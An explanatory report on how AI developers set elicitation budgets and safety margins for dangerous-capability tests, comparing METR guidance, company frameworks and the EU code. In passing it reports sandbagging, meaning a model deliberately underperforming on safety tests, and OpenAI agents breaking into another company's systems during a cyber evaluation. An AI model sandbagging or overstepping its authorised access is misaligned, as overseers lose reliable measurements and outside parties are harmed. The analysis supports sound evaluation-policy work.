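# Setting elicitation budgets from the estimated gains of post-training enhancements

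## What an elicitation budget is and why test scores depend on it

Developers of advanced AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer systems. The result depends both on the model and on how much work the testers put into bringing out what it can do. Evaluators call this work elicitation. An elicitation budget is the compute (processing time on AI chips), data, staff time and calendar time that testers use for elicitation before they accept a result. The budget is hardest to set for a partly trained model, because the developer has not yet added much of what will make the finished product useful.

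Suppose a developer is halfway through training a large model and wants to know whether it is getting close to a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which the developer's safety rules require stronger safeguards. The developer gives the latest saved version of the model a hacking exercise in which it must type commands to find a hidden file on a server. The model has processed a lot of text about computer security, but nobody has yet trained it to follow instructions. So it continues the exercise as if it were a page from a textbook, makes up the server's replies, and types commands in a format that the testing program cannot read. It scores close to zero. This score could mean that the model lacks the dangerous skill, or that it has the skill and a week of further training would bring it out.

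Developers face this question before a model is finished. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, a model that reaches the Critical level needs safeguards during development, regardless of plans for release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that view after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessment. The company did not conclude that Astra met the threshold until 1 September, after more evaluations (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

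### Checkpoints and the stages of training

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a typical sequence of training stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of general text. The Olmo team assembled a pool of about 9 trillion tokens for this stage. Midtraining uses a more specialised pool of about 2 trillion tokens, with more weight on skills such as mathematics, code and reasoning. A further stage gets the model used to long documents. These stages produce a base model, which post-training turns into one that answers questions and carries out tasks. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists three post-training steps for the earlier OLMo 2: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimization (training on pairs of answers, one better than the other),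 and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its answer passes a check.

A checkpoint is a version of the model saved during training, and it may not have had any post-training. *How2Everything* (2026) includes checkpoint scores on a benchmark of how-to instructions, which show why it is risky to draw a straight line through early results. The OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.09 after 9,000 training steps, 7.10 after 187,000, and only 8.39 after 557,000. A smaller version with 1 billion parameters scored 1.59 at the end of pretraining, 6.39 at the end of midtraining, and 5.96 after post-training. These results cover only one benchmark and two small models, and the final dip may be noise, but extending the smaller model's pretraining curve would still have missed the fourfold rise during midtraining.

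The same base model can also be post-trained in different ways. *Represented but misread* compares three lines of post-training that the Olmo team applied to a single 7-billion-parameter base model: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that used reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. What a checkpoint can do therefore depends on the treatment it is given.

Testing raw checkpoints can still help a developer compare them. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) describes ASAP, a way of testing base models on agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps with tools. The paper uses ASAP to test nine checkpoints from five stages of pretraining on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, and tracks which behaviours improved as training went on. In a separate check, models kept their ranking after the same light fine-tuning.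 But a ranking doesn't show whether a model has reached a threshold, because post-training could raise every score by an unknown amount without changing the order. The increase can be large. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, measured a 5% success rate on agent tasks for raw GPT-4 and 30% for a version with OpenAI's post-training.

### Five kinds of enhancement

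A post-training enhancement is any technique that improves a trained model without repeating the main training run. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) sorted these techniques into five kinds in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*.

- Tools: a chatbot opens a calculator to split a restaurant bill, or a web browser to look up a train time.
- Prompting: the user asks the model to work step by step, or pastes in one good cover letter before asking for another.
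- Scaffolding: a scaffold is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop for acting over many steps. A coding assistant that edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again is working inside one.
- Choosing among solutions: the model answers the same sum seventy times, and if fifty answers are "5" and twenty are "4", the program submits "5".
- Better fine-tuning data: a company that wants help with customer letters trains the model on the few thousand that its best staff wrote, and leaves out the rest of the archive.

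The kinds of enhancement overlap, since many scaffolds also generate several candidate answers and pick one. Davidson and colleagues classify ordinary instruction tuning as better data, so the checkpoint in the hacking exercise lacks an enhancement of that kind even before anyone works on prompts.

For someone setting a budget, the useful difference between the kinds of enhancement is whether they require more resources during training or each time the model answers. Davidson and colleagues estimated both the extra training and the extra compute per answer for each technique.

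| Kind | Example | Extra training, as a share of the original training compute | Compute per answer, as a multiple of the usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | none | 10 |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores many routes through a programming problem | none | about 80 |
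| Choosing among solutions | A fine-tuned "verifier" model rates 100 answers to a maths problem | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Better data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 10% | 1 |

Toolformer only has to be trained once, but the verifier uses 200 times as much compute on every question on the test, and again each time a question is repeated. The verifier's extra compute is test-time compute, meaning compute used while the model answers, through longer reasoning, more steps or more attempts.

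These figures leave out labour, which can be the larger expense. In one case from Davidson and colleagues' survey, researchers improved a verifier by having people mark each step of a solution as right or wrong. The fine-tuning took about 0.001% of the original training compute, but it used 800,000 marked steps. At five seconds a step, marking them would take more than a thousand hours. The techniques also date from 2023 or earlier, so the table is a better guide to the general pattern of costs than to specific amounts. The survey expressed the benefit of each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve performance as much.

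### The budget and the allowance

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do on a test. A budget for this work can specify staff, time and money. METR (2024) designed an example protocol for testing whether models can carry out harmful tasks autonomously, and aimed for one that a small team could complete in around a month with a few million dollars. The staff time needed can also be modest. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), METR's study of how long a task AI models can complete included two to three engineer-weeks of tuning scaffolds for two of the models.

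Any budget leaves some elicitation gap, which is the difference between what a test measured and what the model could do with more or better elicitation. The test itself can't show how large the gap is, but evidence of it appears when someone else gets better results from the same model. Careful researchers therefore present their scores as lower bounds. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used one general scaffold with larger token budgets and repeated submissions, and describes its results as a conservative lower bound because more elaborate search methods might change them. *Frontier Lag* (2026) goes further, arguing that a claim about capabilities is only a claim about one test configuration if it omits how the testers elicited them.

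The developer in the opening case must decide how much to spend on elicitation before the test, and how large an allowance to make for improvements that users or outsiders will find afterwards, perhaps with techniques that nobody has invented yet. The allowance is a margin added to the measured result or subtracted from the threshold.

Under METR's guidelines for eliciting capabilities, evaluators sign two declarations, one about the budget and one about the allowance. In the first, they state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, so another team would be unlikely to beat their score by much. In the second, they state that their safety margin is sufficient. METR would ideally check both in retrospect, by having another team try to raise the score and by comparing the projected performance with what agents later achieve. In METR's protocol, evaluators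 likewise elicit capabilities, run the test and score it before they adjust the score for further training or for some number of months of additional elicitation.

A larger elicitation budget lets testers apply more of the known techniques that would otherwise raise scores after the test, so the allowance for later gains can be smaller. Some allowance is still needed because no budget can cover techniques that don't exist yet. An allowance is also a poor substitute for elicitation when the budget is close to zero. If the halfway checkpoint scored zero because its commands were unreadable, adding a 20% margin still gives zero, and adding a fixed number of points would be a guess not based on any measurement.

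Davidson and colleagues want evaluators both to use the best available enhancements during the test and to treat the result as a lower bound, adding a "safety buffer", for example by lowering the success rate at which a task counts as passed. They also expect that a developer could use less elicitation and a smaller buffer if it monitors how people use the model after release and can cut off a risky enhancement. This depends on the developer keeping control of the model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points out that once a model is released, the provider loses control of the capabilities it failed to measure, especially when anyone can download the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). METR expects later gains to come both from the developer, which will keep improving the model before the next round of tests, and from malicious or reckless outsiders, especially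 anyone who has stolen the weights.

### Why evaluators test an enhanced model

It may seem odd, even unfair, to improve a model before testing it for danger. METR gives three reasons for doing so.

First, someone may modify the model. If the developer publishes the weights, someone steals them, or the developer's employees can alter the model, the harm may come from a fine-tuned version that the developer never tested.

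Second, even when the weights are secure, users of a widely available model will try many approaches. A few testers using one standard prompt will cover only a small part of what those users try, and it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompts and tools might achieve.

The third reason is that outside evaluators may not be able to trust a low score, because a developer could adjust a model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying capability. An evaluator who actively tries to raise the score makes this kind of rigging harder.

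Each reason calls for a different kind of elicitation. If someone might modify the model, the test should include fine-tuning, while a public release behind an interface mainly needs prompts, tools and scaffolds. The second reason matters little yet for the halfway checkpoint, which no customer will use. The first does apply, because employees have access to the checkpoint and thieves might get it. The developer also plans to post-train the model, which is another reason to include fine-tuning.

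METR describes its guidelines as informed guesses, and it had not yet run a full evaluation by its own method when it wrote them. That should lower confidence in the procedure, but it matters less for the three reasons, which depend on who can access a model and what they could do with it.

### What an error costs in each direction

If evaluators put too little effort into elicitation, they can miss a dangerous capability. The developer then takes the low score to mean that the model lacks the capability, keeps the ordinary safeguards, and continues training or releases the model. Someone else could then bring out the capability by doing the week of fine-tuning that the evaluators skipped. If the developer has released the weights openly, it can't undo the mistake.

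Too much effort also has drawbacks. The tests take longer, and a high score triggers safeguards that can slow work further. In the Astra case, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the overhead of new monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (inference is the running of a model, as opposed to its training). A significant number of Astra workloads were paused while engineers moved them into more secure environments. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the slower development could delay any release. OpenAI also warned that, after release, the extra checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including the work of people who defend computer systems.

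The finding about Astra led to stricter security for Astra workloads and to monitoring of all Astra use that involves tools. OpenAI ties its two-week pause in some training to a separate incident in July, when OpenAI agents running a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI later confirmed that Astra met the threshold, so the added security and monitoring protected against a real capability, whereas a false alarm would have required the same work without that benefit.

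Over-elicitation can produce such an alarm in two ways. Testers may reach the threshold only by using compute, data or expertise that no plausible threat actor (a person or group who might misuse the model) has. Microsoft's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), ties elicitation resources to those of the relevant actors. Testers may also give the model too much help. METR allows evaluators to fix or excuse failures that look trivial, such as a garbled prompt, and acknowledges that this will overestimate the model's abilities if some of those failures reflected real limits.

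One of the two errors is worse than the other, and METR's protocol treats them differently. METR recommends very cautious thresholds for a first, fairly cheap evaluation. If a model crosses one, the developer will often pause and build more thorough tests before taking expensive action against a risk that might not exist. A false alarm then does much less harm, since it leads to a delay and a second round of testing instead of a full set of safeguards. METR concedes that this creates a loophole, because a developer under commercial pressure could design the second round to give the answer it wants. METR therefore recommends that independent experts scrutinise the new tests and their results, in public where possible.

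## What developers' frameworks and the EU code require

METR's protocol is only advice. A developer's commitments are in its own safety framework, a public document that describes how the company will find and control severe risks. Companies that have signed the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) have made further commitments. Two laws give these documents some force. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that a provider of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show that it complies with the EU AI Act by signing the code, which requires it to send a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. It is still unclear what would count as a violation, and vague commitments are harder to violate.

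Five company frameworks and the EU code show the range of what developers have accepted. The frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, at version 2; Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised twice in 2025; and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, both from February 2025. None of the five gives a figure for elicitation effort or for the allowance, although Anthropic's once gave both.

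| Document | Elicitation effort | Allowance for later improvements | Trigger for a new test or report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk | None stated | A report every 3 to 6 months, plus an extra analysis for a significantly more capable release or a significantly riskier internal model |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Enough to approximate what the adversary in the threat model could extract | The result is a lower bound; no figure | A new frontier model, a major new agent, wider access or an unexpected jump in capability |
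| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Scaffolding and other additions that users are likely to make | An alert threshold below the dangerous level; no figure | Regular tests, more frequent if progress speeds up |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Resources extrapolated to those of the threat actor | None stated | Several stages of development, then at least every 6 months |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Tests of the model's maximum capability | None stated | Training, release and major updates |
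| EU code, July 2025 | State-of-the-art methods that at least match misuse actors; 20 working days as a guide | A safety margin that covers weak elicitation and later gains; no figure | Points that the provider chooses, plus a report at least every 6 months for its most capable models |

### How much effort the documents require

Under OpenAI's framework, evaluations should approximate what the adversary in the threat model (the company's account of who might cause severe harm, and how) could get out of the model it plans to release. Testers use the most capable settings and the best scaffolds available at the time. They also use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, which may mean training a separate variant. The work depends on how much access outsiders will have. If OpenAI is going to release the weights, testers should add methods such as fine-tuning.

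At OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry, the concern is a novice with basic technical training who wants to make a known weapon. At the Critical threshold, the concern includes an expert who could develop a new and highly dangerous one. An expert can judge the model's answers and correct its course, so testing for the Critical threshold needs more skilled staff. But OpenAI doesn't specify staff days or compute for either threshold, so two careful teams could follow the same rule and set very different budgets.

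Microsoft's framework comes closer to setting a budget. Testers fine-tune, prompt and scaffold the model, then must extrapolate from the resources they used to those available to the actors in the threat model. The company therefore doesn't have to spend as much as a hostile government would. Suppose a model scores 20% on a hacking test after one engineer-week of elicitation, 26% after two and 32% after four. Each doubling of effort adds six points. A threat actor with 32 engineer-weeks could double the effort three more times, so the extrapolated score is 50%. This method only works if the testers have measured the model at several levels of effort, and the estimate will be too low if the actor finds a technique that makes the score jump.

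The EU code combines a standard based on the threat actor with one based on current practice. Signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation, such as fine-tuning the model and adjusting test-time compute, tools and scaffolds. At a minimum, their elicitation must match the abilities of the relevant misuse actors and the model's expected use. The code also covers the evaluation team's resources, including enough compute for long runs and for repeating them. It gives at least 20 working days as a suitable period for most risks and methods, which is the only figure for effort in the six documents. The 20 days cover the whole evaluation, from designing the test to analysing the results, so a team that spends 15 days building its test could meet this figure with a week of elicitation.

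Google DeepMind considers ordinary users as well as attackers. Its testers try to add the scaffolding and other improvements that people are likely to build around the model. Amazon aims to find the upper limit of what the model can do. As written, this is the most demanding of the six standards, but it gives testers no way to know when to stop.

Anthropic's current commitment is the least specific. The company says it will put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, and into sharing what it finds. The policy describes the threat actors for known chemical and biological weapons as people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new weapons, it describes a well-resourced team, perhaps with millions of dollars and the help of recent PhDs from leading programmes. A tester could turn those descriptions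 into two elicitation budgets, but the policy doesn't require this.

Anthropic relies more on scrutiny after the fact. When a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see the missing material and publish comments on the quality of the analysis. Anthropic wants these reviewers to know how capability evaluations can mislead. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can also request a review. For other reports, Anthropic only aims to get outside review. Separately, a third party checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, and nothing more. This reviewer could catch a late report but would have no rule for judging whether an attempt at elicitation was too weak.

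### What the documents require for later improvements

The EU code has the most detailed requirement. When a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin suited to that risk. The margin must account for capability gains after the assessment, weak elicitation during it, and the chance that safeguards will fail. Signatories can also consider how accurate similar past assessments were. The code leaves the size of the margin to the signatory, who must be ready to defend it to the AI Office.

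OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge in real use, because scaffolds and other techniques keep improving. It says it includes this uncertainty in its assessments, watches for new techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed. The framework doesn't explain how the uncertainty should change a decision. Two assessors could both take it into account and still disagree about whether to treat a model that scores just below the threshold as having crossed it.

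OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. It then checks the finding with more expensive "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour) or laboratory studies. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results alongside other evidence, such as how robust the tests were, and can ask for a deep dive. The indicative thresholds are a natural place for a numerical margin. OpenAI could set them low enough to cover some months of outside improvement, but it doesn't commit to doing this.

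OpenAI separately addresses sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a safety test than it would under real conditions. If OpenAI finds that a model has the ability and tendency to sandbag, it may either find elicitation methods that overcome this or use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored. This reverses the usual treatment, in which the measured score is the lower bound, but the framework again gives no method for calculating the bound.

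Google DeepMind builds the allowance into an alert threshold, which a model should reach before it becomes dangerous. The margin between the two should be large enough to last until the next test. If progress is fast enough to use up that margin, DeepMind can test more often or move the threshold.

Anthropic's policy has no equivalent margin, but in one recent case the company dealt with the same uncertainty in another way. In February 2026 it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. When it launched the previous model, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. Anthropic therefore did some of the work that the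 next level would have required without first proving that the model had reached it. This approach can replace a margin when the extra work is a report, but it is a much greater burden when the next level requires a halt in development.

### What triggers a new test

Microsoft's framework has the clearest schedule. The company checks a model during pretraining, after pretraining and before deployment, and then at least every six months to see what progress in fine-tuning and tools has added. Under the EU code, signatories must also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at points they define in advance, which can be dates, amounts of training compute or stages of development.

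Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must include evaluation results for every model it covers, but the policy doesn't specify how recent those results must be. Anthropic must also publish an analysis outside this schedule when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must do the same within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (the model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) or from automated research. Both requirements depend on what Anthropic already believes about the model. If its testers have underestimated a new model, the model won't appear significantly more capable, and Anthropic won't have to publish the extra analysis that might have exposed the mistake.

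Most of OpenAI's triggers for testing are events. The company must test each new frontier model that it plans to release and any agent that substantially advances capabilities, even one that only staff will use. It may also have to re-evaluate an existing model if it lets customers fine-tune the model or publishes the weights, because outsiders can then do more with it. Smaller updates need a test if their capabilities have risen unexpectedly. The triggers don't include better scaffolds built by outsiders, although these could raise a model's abilities without any action by OpenAI. The company would have to notice them through its general monitoring of new techniques.

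These differences affect whether a developer has to test the halfway checkpoint. Microsoft's rule requires testing during pretraining. The EU code lets a provider choose a point halfway through training as a trigger for testing. OpenAI selects a checkpoint for testing if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover models that the public or its own staff already use, so its policy sets no test date for a checkpoint that is still in training, though the company can choose to test one.

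OpenAI's approach requires a good forecast, and in July 2026 one of its estimates was too low. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it had underestimated what the model could do. Monitoring and elicitation are different safeguards, but they fail in the same way if a developer begins them only once it expects a model to be dangerous. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning on models at or above the level of Sol, an earlier model, so it no longer has to make a fresh judgement each time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also includes containing models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) during research, which can start before a model has a test score.

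On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which mostly dates from December 2023 and, in its view, no longer suits the systems it is building. It was still using the existing version two weeks later, when it rated Astra as Critical. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets the California law and the EU code but leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The Frontier Governance Framework also covers harmful manipulation, while the Preparedness Framework leaves persuasion to other company policies. Someone who sets elicitation budgets at OpenAI therefore can't take the full list of risks to test from the Preparedness Framework alone.

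### How the numerical rules came and went

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was far more specific. It set out levels of capability and the protections each one required. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the protections in place before a model reached the next level. A promise to pause needs a test that gives warning in time, and Anthropic attached four numbers to its tests:

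- Effort: testers should use about 1% of the training compute for elicitation. For a training run with $100 million of compute, that would be $1 million.
- Interval: the company would test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch progress in fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so a method that halves the compute needed for a given result doubles it.
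- Buffer: a test should give warning while the model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level.
- Pass mark: a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts.

Scaling up a model between tests could use up most of its safety buffer. Suppose a model passes its safety test with exactly the required buffer, so that it would become dangerous at six times its present effective compute. The next test comes at four times. Just before that test, the remaining margin is 6 divided by 4, or a factor of 1.5. A new prompting method with a compute-equivalent gain of 2 could then push the model past the threshold before it was tested again. The three-month rule was meant to catch such gains.

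The low pass mark was another allowance. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts isn't reliable, but an attacker who can recognise a success can keep trying. Ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 give a 90% chance. Better elicitation might also raise the success rate on each attempt.

Other developers soon published their own testing intervals. OpenAI (2023) released the first version of its framework that December and called for new evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic advance. In May 2024, Google DeepMind said it aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

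These multiples are hard to compare without a rate of growth. In an example from Anthropic's current policy, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, reaching a multiple *m* takes 12 × ln(*m*) / ln(9) months. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, and reaching each multiple would take half as long.

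| Early rule | Compute multiple | Calendar limit | Months to reach the multiple at ninefold growth a year | At 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | more than 2 | none | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 | 3 months | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 | 3 months | 9.8 | 4.9 |

At either rate, developers would usually have reached the three-month limit before the compute multiples between one generation of models and the next. Within a single training run, effective compute rises much faster, so the compute multiples matter more. A developer that tests at fourfold steps and also tests the finished model will test at about 1.6%, 6%, 25% and 100% of the final compute. It does three quarters of the training between the last two tests. If it tests the halfway checkpoint, finishing the run only doubles the compute, so neither the fourfold nor the sixfold rule would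 by itself require another test before the end. OpenAI's rule applied only when compute more than doubled, so an exact doubling would fall just short of the threshold.

Anthropic reviewed its first year under these rules in October 2024 and reported several lapses. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late because its teams had used the time to improve elicitation. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as step-by-step prompting and choosing the best of several answers. In one domain, the tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic said its methods couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It judged that the lapses had created minimal risk at most, and that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low.

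The second version of the policy, published at the same time, replaced most of the numbers. Anthropic kept the fourfold interval but extended the calendar limit from three months to six, because the shorter limit had pushed teams towards frequent tests rather than thorough ones. Testers now had to match the effort expected of potential adversaries instead of following the 1% rule. Informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect the results replaced the sixfold buffer. Anthropic also stopped relying on tests specified in advance, including the old pass mark, and required a positive argument that each model was far enough from the thresholds.

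That standard lasted until early 2026. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. If the model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic first had to add stronger safeguards and do a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model didn't need even stronger ones. Whether a model was far enough from a threshold had become a matter of argument, but Anthropic still had to show that its model was.

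Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed the compute interval as well. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite would build on what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It also justified the change in its commitments by arguing that if one developer pauses while others with weaker protections carry on, the world may end up less safe. Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and no longer promises to follow those recommendations unilaterally. This argument is about how a company should respond once it has found a danger. It is a weaker argument for dropping rules about how thoroughly to look for one, since a developer can elicit a model's capabilities thoroughly without pausing for long.

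The other two companies had dropped their multiples a year earlier. Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision replaced the sixfold and three-month aims with regular testing and adjustable alert thresholds. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its doubling rule with the list of events it still uses. It said advances in reasoning could now produce new capabilities with less training, which let it release better models more often. A trigger based on training compute will miss some of those gains.

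### How an outside assessment scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* came out in December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its framework. A team from the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

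| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, including monitoring models against thresholds | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risk decisions | 20% | 75% |

The top score was lowest in risk analysis and evaluation, where a company states how much risk it will accept and turns that into measurable indicators. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". The allowance is a margin measured from a threshold, so nobody can check its size unless the threshold is measurable. The assessment also argues that thresholds should include safety margins, because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. It adds that safeguards may need updating when outsiders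 develop better scaffolds, even if the model stays the same.

Its main criticism about wording also applies to elicitation. Companies often promise to act "as appropriate", so an outsider cannot predict their decisions or tell whether they have kept their word. If a company gave a figure for the compute used in fine-tuning, a regulator could compare it with what a plausible attacker could afford, and could see whether the company had lowered its standard from one version to the next.

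The SaferAI team scored written commitments, which may be stronger or weaker than what a company does in practice. It mainly assessed whether a commitment was present, with less attention to its quality, and it acknowledges that scoring involves subjective judgement. Anthropic's 34% is for an earlier version of its policy, which still had the fourfold interval and the duty to match adversaries, so the score doesn't apply to version 3.4.

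### The case for figures and the case for judgement

Anthropic's experience is the best evidence against fixed numbers. Its three-month deadline hindered good elicitation, and its sixfold buffer depended on a prediction that its evaluators didn't know how to make. The company also found that specific methods can become outdated as research advances. It still regards a precise buffer as a goal, but says the science of evaluations isn't mature enough to justify one.

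Compute can also be a poor measure of elicitation effort. In Davidson and colleagues' survey, human marking improved a verifier, and such marking uses almost no compute. A team could therefore spend its full 1% of compute without doing that work. Some of Anthropic's evaluations in 2024 lacked step-by-step prompting even though the 1% rule was in force.

Numerical commitments, however, made lapses easy to find. Because Anthropic had set a deadline and promised a sixfold buffer, it could report that it was three days late and that one domain lacked the buffer. Nobody could identify a comparable failure under a promise of significant effort. Relying on judgement also leaves more room for the commercial pressure that METR warned about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found several revisions in which companies had weakened or blurred their commitments without a clear justification.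 Anthropic did explain its changes in 2024, and readers could follow the explanation because they could compare the old figures with the new text.

The arguments against numbers are strongest for the allowance, because a developer has to predict what other people will discover. They are weaker for the elicitation budget, because a company knows how many staff days and how much compute it used and which techniques it tried, and it can set a minimum for each before the test begins. The minimums will go out of date, but the company can revise them for each new model and publish the reason. If the budget had included the list of techniques, the company would have noticed that the prompting technique was missing.

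A fixed retest interval is easy to check, which may be why the six-month interval remains in Microsoft's framework and the EU code now that the compute multiples are gone. But when progress is faster, more change happens within a fixed interval. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it triples in six months. If that pace doubles, it grows ninefold in six months, well beyond the largest gap any early rule allowed.

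## Choosing whose effort the test must match

Microsoft's extrapolation rule and the EU code's minimum both depend on what a threat actor could do, so a tester following them must first decide which actor to stand in for. Developers' frameworks vary in how much they help with this. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collected the descriptions of threat actors in twelve of them, covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no threat actors, and others used labels such as "well-resourced" without explaining them. The most usable description came from a smaller company, Magic, and is already close to a budget. It specifies a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of compute. Microsoft scored 75% for matching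 elicitation to threat actors in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, but the reviewers still wanted to know what resources it assumes those actors have.

### Four kinds of access

An actor's access to the model determines which enhancements are available and for how long.

| Who | Prompts, tools, scaffolds and repeated attempts | Fine-tuning | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| User with ordinary access | Yes, within usage limits | No | Until the developer closes the account or withdraws the model |
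| Customer with fine-tuning access | Yes, within usage limits | Only the models and methods on offer | Until the developer closes the account or ends the service |
| Thief with the weights | Yes, on the thief's own hardware | Any method the thief can afford | Indefinitely |
| Public after an open-weight release | Yes, on anyone's hardware | Any method, and people can share the results | Indefinitely |

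An ordinary user can't fine-tune the model but can buy a lot of test-time compute. The developer still runs the model, so if the developer monitors use and can cut off access, the elicitation budget only has to cover what users could achieve before the next test.

Fine-tuning customers get a restricted service. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), OpenAI offered supervised fine-tuning of three GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement learning on o4-mini, all released in April 2025. Google offered supervised fine-tuning of several Gemini models, including 2.5 Pro, with safety measures in place. According to *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, such access is generally very limited compared with having the weights. Evaluators can imitate this customer closely by using the same service. They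 may then spend much of their budget on data, since a customer could arrive with thousands of worked examples that the evaluators would have to find or write.

A thief faces no usage limits or filters. The halfway checkpoint belongs in the theft category, so a test of it must include the post-training a thief would add. However, the people who would gain most from a stolen model may not be able to steal one. Google DeepMind makes this argument about chemical and biological weapons in its framework, as quoted by Zhang. It argues that a model would most help low- and medium-resourced actors, who are unlikely to be a serious theft threat. The argument weakens if a more capable thief sells or publishes the weights.

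Publishing a model's weights removes the limits on who can work on it. The US telecommunications agency NTIA gives the example of Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it. People who run such a model on their own machines are also harder to monitor. A novice can download a version that an expert has already fine-tuned, so the novice's own skill no longer limits what they can do. The number of capable actors also grows. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how falling costs steadily enlarge the group of actors who find a capability worth acquiring.

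Few developers of open-weight models appear to test with this in mind. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation approaches the paper proposes for such models, and most met none.

### The red team as a substitute

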